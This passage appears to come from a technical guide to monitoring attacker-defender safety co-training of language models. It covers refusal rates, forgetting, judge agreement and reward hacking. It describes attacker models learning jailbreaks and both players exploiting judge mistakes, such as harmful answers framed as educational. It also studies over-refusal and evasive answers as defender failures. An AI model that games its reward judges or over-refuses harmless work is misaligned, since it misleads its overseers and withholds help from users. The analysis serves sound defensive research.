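A group of attempts with no successes gives the attacker no training signal. With groups of 16, the share of such groups rises from 44% to 85% when the attacker's success rate falls from 5% to 1%. MAGIC uses groups of four, and at the 3.8% success rate of its step-300 attacker, about 86% of groups would have no successes. The defender likewise gets no signal from attacks that it always blocks. Both models can then stop changing, and the flat training curves look like convergence.

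A team that logs the share of uniform groups should count groups where every attack failed separately from groups where every attack succeeded, because the two need opposite responses. If all-failure groups become more common, the team can replay some of their attacks against the frozen starting defender to see whether the attacks have become weaker.

The average success rate is a bad substitute for this count. If every seed request has a 20% chance of success, only 2.8% of groups of 16 are uniform. If instead a fifth of the requests have a 96% chance and the rest have a 1% chance, the average is still 20%, but about 79% of groups are uniform. The attacker learns very little from either kind of request, because the easy ones nearly always succeed and the hard ones nearly always fail.

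Real groups can also be uniform more often than the formula predicts for their requests. If an attacker writes nearly the same text 16 times, it will usually get the same result each time, so the learning signal also shrinks as attacks become less varied.

Other parts of the reward can hide the loss. MAGIC adds or subtracts 1 for harm, 0.5 for refusal and 0.5 for the attacker's format. Suppose the defender refuses all four attacks on a harmful request, and one of the attacks breaks the format. The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and −2, and the advantages are about +0.58 for each well-formed attack and −1.73 for the other. The group counts as informative, but the attacker learns only about formatting from it. DACE's diversity bonus creates similar differences, because a failed attack still earns half the bonus for trying a rarely used strategy. The bonus can keep an attacker exploring, but it doesn't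 indicate which attacks work. The team should therefore count uniform groups by success label as well as by total reward.

### Do shared weights weaken the attacker?

The argument of La Malfa and colleagues that shared weights lead to conflicting updates can be stated in terms of gradients. A gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to raise a reward. If *r* is the defender's reward and −r the attacker's, the two roles have the gradients

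g_D = average of r × ∇ log p(answer | attack)

g_A = average of −r × ∇ log p(attack)

Training one model for both roles adds these together. Now consider one defender step with learning rate η. To a first approximation, the attacker's expected reward changes by

−η × |g_D|² + η × (g_A · g_D)

The first term is what the attacker loses because the defender has improved, and it would be there with separate weights too. The second exists only because the weights are shared. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, it is negative, and the defender's step also damages the attacker's ability to write attacks. (La Malfa and colleagues write the whole change as a single product of gradients. Splitting it by role separates the effect of sharing.)

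So the argument depends on whether the gradients really oppose each other. They are computed on different texts written under different instructions, and in a large network they could be nearly unrelated. The paper's main text derives the conflict but does not measure it. A team could measure it by computing the gradients separately on an attacker batch and a defender batch, then logging the cosine of the angle between them. Values that stay clearly below zero would support the argument. The same chart should show the cosine between two batches for the *same* role, because noisy gradients can look unrelated even when their averages are not.

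Part of the argument also applies when the attacker and defender have separate weights. The attacker still learns to avoid attacks that the defender resists, as it should.

La Malfa and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with their own separate-adapter method. In the cross-play test, each method's attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests for the other method's defender, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers. They also tested both attackers against the same untrained Qwen model.

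| Model size | Attacker | Against the untrained model | Against the other method's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Self-RedTeam | 18% | 6% |
| 3 billion | separate adapters | 35% | 17% |
| 7 billion | Self-RedTeam | 9% | 6% |
| 7 billion | separate adapters | 24% | 18% |

The cross-play column mixes attacker strength with defender strength, because the two attackers faced different defenders. With 100 requests, the 95% intervals are also wide, at roughly 2% to 13% for the 6% result and 10% to 26% for the 17% result. The results against the untrained model are easier to interpret, and they show that the separately trained attackers were stronger.

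La Malfa and colleagues also conclude that Self-RedTeam's defender is markedly more permissive, but the evidence for this is thinner. At 7 billion parameters, replacing the untrained model with a trained defender cut attack success by a quarter for the separate-adapter attacker and by a third, or three requests, for Self-RedTeam's attacker. Most of the gap in cross-play therefore seems to come from the attackers. Also testing each attacker against its own method's defender would make this much clearer.

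Stronger attackers also don't prove that colliding gradients were the cause, because the methods differ in whether they train the whole model or a small adapter. That difference could affect the attacker whether or not it shares parameters with the defender. A cleaner experiment would compare one shared adapter with two separate ones and keep everything else the same. The benefit to the defender also depends on model size. With 3 billion parameters, the separate-adapter defender had the lower attack success rate on all five attack measures in the main comparison, but with 14 billion, Self-RedTeam had the lower rate on four of them.

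Another system gave contrary results. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model for both roles, a method they call Safety Self-Play. When they split the roles between two models, the defenders ended up weaker. For example, GCG's success rate against their Qwen defender rose from 1.7% to 5.8%. The attacker with shared weights also succeeded on 59% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, so sharing weights doesn't always produce a weak attacker. These results don't rule out a gradient conflict, but they suggest that other parts of the training recipe can matter more.

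### Defenders that forget old attacks

Each update trains the defender on the attacks in the current batch. If the attacker moves on to new tactics, the batch no longer includes the old ones, and later updates can undo the defender's resistance to them. The defender may still do well against the current attacker, so the loss won't show up in the live success rate.

Yu and colleagues define forgetting with a bank of attacks from an earlier step t₀, made up of those that succeeded against the defender at that step:

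F(t₀, t) = average over the bank of (success rate against the defender at step t − success rate at step t₀)

The defender counts as having forgotten if F exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. This definition detects a defender that has become more vulnerable than it was when the attacks first worked, but it can miss one that learned to block them and then lost that ability. Suppose the attacks in a bank succeed 90% of the time at step 0, 10% at step 100 and 60% at step 200. The defender has lost most of what it learned, but F(0, 200) is −30 points.

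If the team builds the bank by trying each attack once and keeping the successes, the bank's success rate at t₀ is 100% by construction, so F can never be positive. The team has to rerun the attacks against the same defender to get a fair baseline.

A more sensitive measurement uses attacks that an earlier defender learned to block. After step 100, the team runs each old attack several times, keeps the ones that the defender resists, and runs those again to set a baseline. If their success rate is above that baseline at any later check, the defender is losing its resistance. Without the second run, some later successes would look like forgetting, because an attack that works 20% of the time will often fail once by luck.

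In DACE's grid, no attacker from an earlier round beat a later defender more than 1.88% of the time. This is good evidence that these defenders didn't forget much, at least against attackers from their own run. The grid doesn't show how much they would have forgotten without DACE's replay pool, which mixes old successful attacks into the defender's training.

Safety Self-Play also uses replay, and Wang and colleagues compare training curves with and without it. Without replay, the attacker's and defender's rewards mirror each other and swing around 0.5, which they interpret as a cycle of forgetting. With replay, the mirroring disappears and the rewards trend upwards.

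The attacker's and defender's reward curves mirror each other because of how the reward is defined. A judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4, so the two always add up to 1. The curves would mirror each other whether or not either model forgot anything, and swings show only that the advantage keeps switching between them. With replay, the attacker practises on old requests where it had failed, and the defender practises on old attacks that had beaten it. If the curves include those exchanges, they average over different material for each role and no longer have to add up to 1. Both curves can then rise, but this doesn't show that both models became stronger against a fixed opponent.

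The ablation is better evidence that replay helps. Removing replay raised the success of six outside attack methods against the Qwen defender by 2.8 to 3.8 percentage points. But those attacks didn't come from earlier stages of the run, so the result doesn't show that forgetting caused the increase.

The replay pool contains old attacks, but it is a poor way to monitor forgetting because it drops those the defender has learned to block. DACE counts the successes *s* and blocks *f* for each attack, and estimates its threat as (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). A new attack starts with one success, so its estimate is 0.67. Both counts shrink by 10% each round, and DACE removes an attack when its estimate falls below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. If each replay counts as one trial, two blocks in consecutive rounds lower the estimate to 0.38 and remove the attack. Safety Self-Play also removes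 an attack once the defender handles it well enough.

This is sensible for training because it concentrates on what the defender still gets wrong. But it removes the attacks that the defender has learned to block, which are the ones needed to check for forgetting. The monitoring bank therefore has to be separate from the replay pool, and it should keep attacks after the defender has beaten them. Its attacks also need to stay out of training, or the bank will measure how well the defender remembers those particular texts.

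## Tracking refusals of harmless requests and the quality of answers

A defender that blocks every attack in the monitoring bank may be refusing every request, or answering so vaguely that it helps nobody. In either case, the attack success rate would be as low as with a useful defender, so a team has to measure separately how often the defender refuses harmless requests and how good its answers are when it doesn't refuse.

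### Computing the benign refusal rate

The benign refusal rate is the fraction of harmless prompts that the defender refuses. Many papers give the compliance rate instead. The two add up to 100% only if every response is either a refusal or a real answer, so unreadable responses need to be counted separately.

The measured refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses an encoder to compare the opening of each answer with a list of standard refusals, and counts a refusal if the similarity exceeds 0.6. This takes little compute, but an answer that begins "I can't advise on that" and then helps is counted as a refusal, while one that opens politely but never addresses the request is not. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as judge and counts a refusal as an error unless the prompt was unsafe.

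Both papers use OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The first reports that an untrained Mistral model refused 1.33% of 913 hard prompts, while Zhang and colleagues' starting model refused 45.3% of theirs. Because the models differ, the gap doesn't measure the difference between the two methods, but it is a good reason not to compare refusal rates across papers.

Sampling settings affect the measured refusal rate. Liu and colleagues remove the private reasoning, cut each answer to 512 tokens and use temperature 0, at which the model always picks its most likely next token. If the defender has a 40% chance of refusing a prompt in normal use, it will probably answer that prompt at temperature 0, so the risk of refusal won't show. Sampling several answers at temperature 1 can reveal a rising refusal rate earlier.

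Repeated sampling also shows whether refusals are concentrated on particular prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) sampled four answers from an 8-billion-parameter model for each of a set of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The model refused 17.5% of the time. If every prompt had been equally likely to be refused, the model would have refused all four times on about 0.1% of prompts. It did so on 9%, and those prompts accounted for just over half of all refusals.

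When the defender refuses a harmless prompt every time, training is least likely to fix the problem. Under GRPO, a group of four refusals gives no learning signal, and the *Self-Mined Hardness* method drops such prompts because it has no compliant answer to train on. A team should therefore log the share of harmless prompts that the defender always refuses, as well as the average refusal rate.

If a safety filter will run alongside the deployed model, the refusal rate on harmless requests should also be measured for the model and filter together. Zhang and colleagues found that filters reduce unsafe answers but add refusals, and that they do more damage when the system refused few harmless prompts without them.

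### Why one set of harmless prompts is not enough

Testing on ordinary requests, such as those in Alpaca, reveals a general collapse, but usually late, because refusals spread first to prompts that resemble the harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that the more alike two prompts are to the model, the more an update on one changes its answers to the other. Harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful stayed highly similar in this sense throughout safety training, although the measurement used only 25 prompts of each kind. The trained models refused more than 20% of the harmful-sounding prompts, while the refusal probability on ordinary ones reached about 10%.

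Borderline prompts give an earlier warning. There are at least two sorts, which Paulus and colleagues call lexical and structural. XSTest uses lexical prompts, which are harmless questions containing an alarming word, such as how to kill a Linux process. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are structural and wrap an innocent request in the role play or hypothetical framing of a jailbreak. OR-Bench is a useful addition because XSTest has become easy. Before attacker-defender training, Qwen models comply with 82% to 98% of XSTest's prompts, depending on the model and the evaluation, which leaves little room to detect an improvement.

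The attacker's harmless rewrites are the only one of these streams that changes during training. The defender's refusal rate on them shows whether the attacker has found a way to provoke refusals, but the calculation must exclude rewrites that are no longer harmless. Suppose the attacker rewrites 100 harmless seeds and makes 30 of them harmful. The defender rightly refuses those 30 and wrongly refuses 7 of the other 70. The raw refusal rate is 37%, but the benign refusal rate is 10%.

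Refusals in this stream can also stay low because the rewrites are too easy. Paulus and colleagues' Llama defender complied with 98.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts before training and 69.9% afterwards, while their Qwen defender fell only from 100% to 94.4%. They think the Llama attacker was too weak to write the harmless prompts that are hardest to recognise as harmless, so its defender never trained on them. The gap they saw between compliance in training and in validation fits this explanation. They suggest adding harmless prompts with a jailbreak structure to the training data but did not try it. A team can watch for the same problem by plotting refusals of the attacker's rewrites beside refusals of a fixed set of such prompts. If refusals rise only on the fixed set, the attacker is not giving the defender the practice it needs.

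### The share of harmless prompts in the batch

How much a defender loses by refusing everything depends on how many of its prompts are harmless. Take Self-RedTeam's reward with the harm and refusal terms both set to 1, and leave out the formatting bonus. A perfect defender earns 2 on every prompt. One that refuses everything earns 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, so if a fraction *b* of the prompts is harmless, its average reward is

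2 × (1 − b) + 0 × b = 2 − 2b

A defender that refuses every prompt earns half the maximum reward when harmful and harmless prompts are equally common. If only 5% of prompts are harmless, it averages 1.9 out of 2, and a reward curve would barely distinguish this useless defender from a perfect one.

Real defenders are not perfect, which makes the problem worse. A harmful answer to a harmful prompt earns −2 instead of +2. If a defender makes this mistake on a fraction *m* of the harmful prompts and answers all the harmless ones well, it earns 2 − 4m(1 − b). Refusing everything pays better when

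m > b / (2(1 − b))

| Harmless share of prompts | Reward for refusing everything | Refusing everything pays better if attacks succeed more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 50% of the time |
| 25% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 1.9 | 2.6% |

At a 5% share, a good defender that fails against 3% of attacks would get a higher reward if it stopped being useful.

Even with a balanced seed file, *b*, the share of harmless prompts, can move away from 50%, because Self-RedTeam's refusal term uses the judge's label for the rewritten prompt. The attacker rewrites half of the seeds in each class, so *b* would fall to 25% if it made all of its harmless seeds harmful, or rise to 75% if it instead made all of its harmful seeds harmless. The team should log the share of harmless prompts at every step, by both the seed's class and the judge's label.

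Harmless prompts can make up an even smaller share of the prompts that affect the update. Suppose a GRPO batch contains 64 harmless and 64 harmful prompts. The defender answers 60 of the harmless prompts well every time, and 20 of the harmful prompts also produce uniform rewards. The learning signal then comes from four harmless prompts and 44 harmful ones, so the harmless share is 8%. The imbalance often corrects itself, because the harmless groups become informative again once the defender starts refusing some of their samples. But if the defender goes from always answering a prompt to always refusing it between two visits, the rewards are uniform both times and provide no signal to correct the refusals. AdvGame can also lose harmless prompts because it skips seeds for which neither rewrite is faithful. If the attacker is less faithful to harmless seeds, the defender trains on fewer of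 them.

Even when harmless prompts consistently make up 50% of the batch, the model can still over-refuse if they are the wrong kind. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested this with supervised training. Over-refusal remained strong when ordinary Alpaca requests were mixed in, but was much lower with harmless prompts built from the innocent parts of the harmful ones, even with far fewer examples. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" appear in both attacks and everyday database work, so the model needs training examples of both uses. The harmless half of a co-training batch should therefore resemble the harmful half as closely as possible.

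### How far refusals can rise, and when

Monitoring only attack success would have missed two of the largest drops in compliance with harmless requests in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In their Llama-3.1-8B model without private reasoning, compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell to 0.528 while the success rate of that dataset's attacks fell from 67.5% to 2.4%, the lowest for any variant of that model in the ablation. The other drop came from LLM-LAT, which uses latent adversarial training, a method that disturbs a model's internal activations during training instead of its prompts. It cut the same model's XSTest compliance from 0.924 to 0.004, or one prompt in 250, while none of the plain harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded.

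That second figure may include failures other than refusals. Paulus and colleagues tested a public checkpoint trained by the same method on the slightly older Llama 3, and it complied with 62% of XSTest. It also scored 15.4 on BBH, a reasoning test on which the other models in the comparison scored between 67 and 72, so the method may produce some broken answers. Liu and colleagues define compliance on harmless prompts as answering correctly, so a broken answer would count as non-compliant even if it wasn't a refusal.

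Liu and colleagues credit private reasoning with preventing the first collapse, comparing a compliance score of 0.528 without it to 0.936 for their full method. But the full method also includes supervised question-and-answer data. With private reasoning and no supervised data, the model scored 0.852, so reasoning accounts for about 32 points of the 41-point difference. Supervised data do not reliably reduce refusals. When Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model whose refusal behaviour had been removed beforehand, adding the data lowered compliance from 0.918 to 0.806.

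Co-training itself seems to reduce compliance with harmless requests. Liu and colleagues trained five models against fixed attacks and, separately, against evolving ones, each with and without the supervised data. In all ten comparisons, the co-trained defender complied with fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts than the defender trained against fixed attacks, by between 0.5 and 10 percentage points. It also resisted that dataset's attacks better every time, so the trade-off is often reasonable.

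Reducing unsafe answers doesn't have to increase refusals of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to review the first model's answers and suggest corrections. Refusals on OR-Bench fell from 45.3% to 9.9%, and unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 4.6%. Both models have to run in deployment, so these figures apply to the pair, not to a single trained defender.

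There is less evidence on when refusals rise. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, refusals of ordinary prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training, which a test of the final model alone could miss. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) examined how strongly updates on harmful prompts push a model towards refusing harmless ones. On 70% to 84% of the wrongly refused prompts, this effect was strong enough to meet the paper's condition for over-refusal, with no downward trend over five epochs (passes through the data). The predicted changes correlated only weakly with the observed ones, at 0.24 to 0.37, so the condition is a poor basis for an alarm.

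These studies used fixed training data. In co-training, the attacker keeps changing what the defender sees, so refusals could rise at any point, and it makes sense to check early and keep checking. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) presents the results usefully by plotting refusals of harmless and harmful prompts at the same checkpoints, one above the other. A good defender's curves move apart. If both rise together, the defender is probably becoming more cautious in general.

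### Three teams, different answers

Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam slightly raised XSTest compliance for all three Qwen models. La Malfa and colleagues measured a decrease for all three, and Paulus and colleagues found almost no change for the one they tested.

| Model | Liu and colleagues | La Malfa and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.872 → 0.890 | 0.960 → 0.932 | |
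| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.948 → 0.960 | 0.912 → 0.888 | 0.824 → 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.956 → 0.963 | 0.984 → 0.968 | |

Compliance measurements for the untrained models differ by more than any effect of training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the highest and lowest starting values are 12.4 points apart, or 31 of the 250 prompts. Training changed compliance by at most seven prompts. The evaluations may have used different answer formats, sampling settings or judges, any of which could change whether the response to a borderline prompt counts as compliance.

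Noise could also explain some of the conflict. La Malfa and colleagues' largest fall is a net loss of seven prompts. If ten prompts changed to refusals and three changed from refusals to answers, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. But Liu and colleagues found a rise at all three model sizes and La Malfa and colleagues found a fall at all three, which suggests that their measurement methods differ systematically. Self-RedTeam seems to have a small effect on these Qwen models, but the direction of that effect is unknown.

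La Malfa and colleagues report two different XSTest compliance figures for their own 7-billion-parameter defender, which shows how unreliable such small differences are. One table gives 0.884, slightly below Self-RedTeam's 0.888. Another gives 0.915, above the untrained model, and their claim that the method improves compliance at this size depends on the higher figure.

The results for Llama differ by more than a few borderline prompts could explain. Paulus and colleagues trained a Self-RedTeam model from the public code, and its compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 98.8% to 72.8%. Liu and colleagues report a fall from 98.4% to 93.6%. XSTest compliance fell by about nine points in the retrained model but rose by 2.5 in Liu and colleagues' model. Leaving out the supervised data might explain part of the larger WildJailbreak drop, since Liu and colleagues' Llama complied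 with 85.2% of those prompts when trained without it. It would not explain the drop on XSTest, where that same model reached 96.7%.

A team can avoid most of this confusion by testing the starting model and every checkpoint with the same prompts, answer format, settings and judge, and by saving the result for each prompt. A published compliance rate is not a safe baseline for the team's own run.

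### What refusal rates miss

A defender can answer nearly every harmless prompt but answer badly. AlpacaEval 2 roughly measures quality by having a language model compare the defender's answers with those of a strong reference model. The score is the share of the defender's answers that the judge prefers, adjusted for length. In three of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the main damage appears in a different measure each time.

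| Trained model | WildJailbreak harmless prompts | XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, self-play without reasoning | 0.984 → **0.528** | 0.924 → 0.985 | 24.7 → 23.3 |
| Qwen 7B, latent adversarial training | 0.992 → 0.884 | 0.948 → **0.552** | 35.0 → 32.2 |
| Qwen 14B, self-play without supervised data | 0.992 → 0.955 | 0.956 → 0.971 | 36.9 → **21.0** |

The Llama model would pass a check based on XSTest and answer quality. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused nearly half of the XSTest prompts, yet its win rate fell by less than three points. The 14-billion-parameter model complied with more XSTest prompts than before training but lost more than two fifths of its win rate.

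Liu and colleagues' ablation of this 14-billion-parameter model helps narrow down the cause. The IFEval column below shows how well the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Qwen2.5-14B | XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.956 | 36.91 | 0.804 | 0.789 |
| Defender trained alone | 0.968 | 22.51 | 0.685 | 0.789 |
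| Self-play | 0.971 | 20.99 | 0.691 | 0.789 |
| Self-play without reasoning | 0.947 | 37.73 | 0.799 | 0.788 |
| Defender alone, with supervised data | 0.969 | 35.50 | 0.746 | 0.789 |
| Self-play with supervised data | 0.963 | 38.09 | 0.743 | 0.789 |

The defender trained alone lost almost as much, so the attacker is not the main cause. The loss appears only when the model learns to reason privately before it answers, plausibly because the reward depends on using the new format and avoiding harm and refusals, but not on the quality of the answer. Supervised data with complete examples of reasoning followed by a helpful answer restored the win rate but recovered only about half of the loss on IFEval, so a team that tracked only the win rate would have missed the remaining loss.

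MMLU scores did not change. Multiple-choice tests are a poor check on answer quality because a model can keep its knowledge and still write worse answers. Their results also depend on how they are scored. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Liu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 52.6% both before and after training, while Paulus and colleagues found that its score fell from 89.8% to 80.0%. The two teams must have used different procedures, because their scores for the untrained model are so far apart. One team may have compared the probabilities of the possible answers, while the other read the answer from the model's text, where a formatting problem would count as an error.

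### Following a helpfulness reward over training

Full benchmarks are too slow to run at every check, so teams usually score answers with a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences. They should score answers to a fixed set of harmless prompts, because the difficulty of live prompts depends on the attacker. The average score must include refusals and unreadable answers. Otherwise, a defender that starts refusing the hardest prompts will appear to improve.

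Each checkpoint's score on a prompt is best compared with the starting model's score on the same prompt. Reward models often prefer longer answers, so the comparison needs an adjustment for length. Let dᵢ be the change in score on prompt *i*, and let ℓᵢ be the change in the logarithm of the answer's length. The team fits a straight line

dᵢ = a + c × ℓᵢ

where *a* estimates the change in score if the length had stayed the same. Suppose the average score rises by 0.30, the answers double in length and *c* is 0.5. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the extra length accounts for 0.35, and the adjusted change is −0.05. The apparent gain was entirely length.

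It is safer to estimate *c* once, before training, using several answers from the starting model to each prompt. Length and quality may change together later in the run, and anyone refitting *c* then could mistake one for the other. Longer answers are sometimes actually better, so the chart should show both the adjusted and unadjusted curves.

Pairwise comparisons are a good second measurement. A judge sees the starting model's answer and the current defender's answer to the same prompt and picks the more helpful one. The judge should see each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. A tie counts as half a win, and a win rate of 50% means no overall change.

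Comparing the defender directly with its starting point also makes a decline easier to see than comparing both with a strong reference model. In the 14-billion-parameter ablation, the win rate against the reference fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single strength and sets its odds of winning by the ratio of strengths, the expected win rate of the trained model against the untrained one is

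0.266 / (0.266 + 0.585) = 31%

where 0.266 and 0.585 are the two models' odds of beating the reference. A fall from 50% to 31% is hard to miss even with a few hundred prompts. The conversion is approximate, because a single strength cannot describe every difference between models.

### How the helpfulness reward can be inflated

If the reward model also contributes to training, the defender can learn which features raise its score. Length is the best-known example, but headings, bullet points, praise for the question and a confident tone may raise the score too, and the length adjustment doesn't correct for those. The most useful warning sign is a rising score with a flat pairwise win rate, especially if the pairwise judge isn't used in training.

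Weaker judges are probably easier to exploit. When Paulus and colleagues replaced their 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, rewards rose. They suspect that the models were exploiting the smaller judge, and warn that higher rewards need not mean better answers. Determining whether the answers improved would require a measurement independent of the judge, as in their comparison of pairwise and single-response judges.

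A total reward can also rise while one of its parts gets worse. Zhang and colleagues reward their second model for improving the first model's answer and for correctly labelling that answer as unsafe, over-refusing or fine. When they gave the improvement reward even if the label was wrong, it came to dominate, and the labelling reward fell during training. They fixed this by making the improvement reward depend on a correct label. The same problem could affect a defender whose reward adds helpfulness to safety, so each term needs separate curves for harmful and harmless prompts.

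### Finding evasive answers

An evasive answer engages with the subject but doesn't provide what the user asked for. Self-RedTeam's reward counts it as a full success on a harmless prompt, unless the judge mistakes it for a refusal. The reward for Zhang and colleagues' main model has the same gap, because it is given for any answer that is neither unsafe nor a wrongful refusal.

AdvGame deliberately trains the defender to respond to harmful requests with something close to evasion. The judge's instructions illustrate this with a request for a chocolate cake recipe, where a complete recipe scores 0 and a vague account of the usual ingredients, with a hint about the oven temperature, scores about 6. A vague answer is the intended response to a request to make explosives, but there is a risk that the defender will also answer harmless requests vaguely.

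A judge can apply the same instructions to the defender's answers to plainly harmless probes, where a high score means the defender is deflecting when it should be helping. The starting model's scores provide the baseline. Paulus and colleagues discourage deflection during training by using a separate compliance judge for harmless seeds, and the probe scores would show whether that is enough.

Checklists give more concrete evidence. For each probe, the team lists what a useful answer must do. For example, a recipe must give quantities, an oven temperature and a baking time, and a program must run. The score is the share of these requirements that the answer meets. If the refusal rate stays at 2% while this share falls from 90% to 60%, the defender is still answering but its answers are less useful. The requests should be unambiguous, because asking for clarification is sometimes the best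 response to a vague one.

Some answers would fit almost any question. A screen for them that takes less compute than the checklist compares an answer's perplexity after its own prompt with its perplexity after an unrelated one, as for attacks and their seeds. A specific answer has much higher perplexity after the unrelated prompt, while a general warning about consulting a professional has nearly the same perplexity after either. The screen can wrongly flag short factual answers, so it should only select answers for the checklist or for a person to read.

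With these counts, the team can plot a single figure that a defender cannot improve by changing the way it avoids a question:

useful answer rate = 1 − refused − evasive − unreadable

where each term is a share of all harmless prompts, and each answer falls into at most one of the categories. Suppose refusals fall from 4% to 2% during training, evasive answers rise from 1% to 15%, and no answers are unreadable. The benign refusal rate has halved, which looks like progress, but the useful answer rate has fallen from 95% to 83%.

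## Comparing the training judge with independent judges

Attack success, refusal rates and evasion scores all depend on a judge's labels, and every judge makes mistakes. Training reinforces a wrongly rewarded output as strongly as a correctly rewarded one. A rising reward can therefore mean that a player has improved or that it has found outputs the judge mislabels.

The attacker gains when the judge labels harmless text as harmful, so it might steer the defender into summarising a crime novel or writing a safety notice that lists a chemical's dangers. The defender gains when the judge labels a harmful answer as safe, perhaps because the answer opens with a warning and is presented as educational.

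Self-RedTeam's judge also labels the prompt, which gives the attacker another way to exploit it. Suppose the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge labels it harmless, but the defender recognises the harm and refuses. The defender gets *h* − *f* instead of *h* + *f*, so its correct refusal lowers its reward by 2*f* and raises the attacker's by the same amount. The attacker also loses 2*r*, because it gets a penalty of *r* for changing the seed's class instead of a bonus of *r* for keeping it. The disguise therefore increases the attacker's reward whenever *f* is greater than *r*.

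Judge mistakes also make up a larger share of the attacker's reward as the defender improves, even if neither model exploits them. For example, a judge might catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones. If 30% of the defender's answers are harmful, about 5% of the attacks that the judge counts as successful are false alarms. That share rises to about 69% if only 1% of the answers are harmful. Late in a successful run, the attacker may therefore be learning mostly from the judge's mistakes.

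### The gap, the rewarded samples and kappa

An independent judge can score the prompts and answers that the training judge has already scored, so the only extra cost is the judging. The simplest signal is the gap between their average scores:

gap at step *t* = mean score from the training judge − mean score from the independent judge

Two judges seldom use a scale in the same way, so the change in the gap between them since step zero matters more than the size of the gap. Mistakes in opposite directions also cancel. If the training judge alone flags 5% of answers and the independent judge alone flags a different 5%, the gap is zero although the judges disagree on 10%. A team should therefore log the two kinds of disagreement separately.

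Disagreements among rewarded samples do the most damage. Suppose the training judge flags 50 of 1,000 answers as harmful, and the independent judge flags only 20 of those 50 and nothing else. The judges disagree on 3% of all answers but on 60% of the attacks that earned a reward. The matching figure for the defender is the share of its supposedly safe answers to harmful prompts that the independent judge flags.

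Raw agreement is misleading when harmful answers are rare. If each judge flags 20 of 1,000 answers and no answer gets both flags, they still agree on the other 960, or 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge flagged answers at the same rate as before but independently of the other. In this example pₑ is 0.02² + 0.98², or 0.9608, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.9608) / 0.0392, or about −0.02, which means the judges agree no better than chance. If both judges had flagged ten of the same answers, raw agreement would rise only to 98%, but kappa would rise to 0.49.

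Kappa can also mislead, because it falls as harmful answers become rarer. The table shows this for two judges with the error rates given above, whose mistakes are independent.

| | 30% of answers harmful | 1% of answers harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Training judge's flags that the second judge confirms | 86% | 30% |
| Answers that only the training judge flags, as a share of all answers | 4.1% | 2.0% |

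The judges are the same in both columns and only the defender has improved, yet a team that watched only kappa or the share of confirmed flags would suspect exploitation. The last row is more useful because it falls when the defender really improves. If it rises, the answers have shifted toward kinds on which the judges disagree. An attacker exploiting the training judge would cause this, but so could a new topic that one judge handles badly, so people have to review a sample of the disputed cases and decide which judge is right.

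These counts can be small (2% of a 208-attack probe is about four answers), so a team should pool several checks or use the live data.

### Averages can hide exploitation, and noise can imitate it

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, used two outside judges alongside a learned reward while training small models about the size of GPT-2. The default judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, each rated the helpfulness of every answer from 1 to 10. For each prompt, Abahana compared neighbouring checkpoints and counted a case of reward hacking if the learned reward rose while the first judge's score fell.

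In 3 of 12 training settings, this happened on individual prompts but never in the checkpoint averages. In one of those settings, 12 of 128 comparisons met the definition. This supports matching scores prompt by prompt, since an average can hide a few exploited prompts.

Most of the cases counted as reward hacking could be noise. In the most aggressive setting, 37 of 256 comparisons counted, meaning that the reward rose while the judge's score fell. The reverse happened 30 times, both scores rose 26 times, and both fell 27 times. If the two scores moved independently, each of the four patterns would be expected 30 times, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. The two outside judges' scores also moved in opposite directions in 9.4% of the comparisons.

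A team can measure this noise by sampling two sets of answers from the same checkpoint and applying the same rule. Only a rate above this noise level is a sign of exploitation.

Abahana also tried to predict the cases from earlier readings, including both judges' scores, their disagreement and answer length. The best model predicted 79% of them, but about five out of six of its alarms were false. The test cases came from the same prompts and runs as the training cases, so the model might do worse on a new run.

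### Planting a known bias in the judge

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when exploitation began, so it is hard to tell whether a detector was early or late. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting the judge's mistake themselves. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who developed Safety Self-Play.) In rubric-based training, a language model scores answers against a written list of criteria. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus for a feature that has nothing to do with those criteria:

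training reward = clean score + α × b

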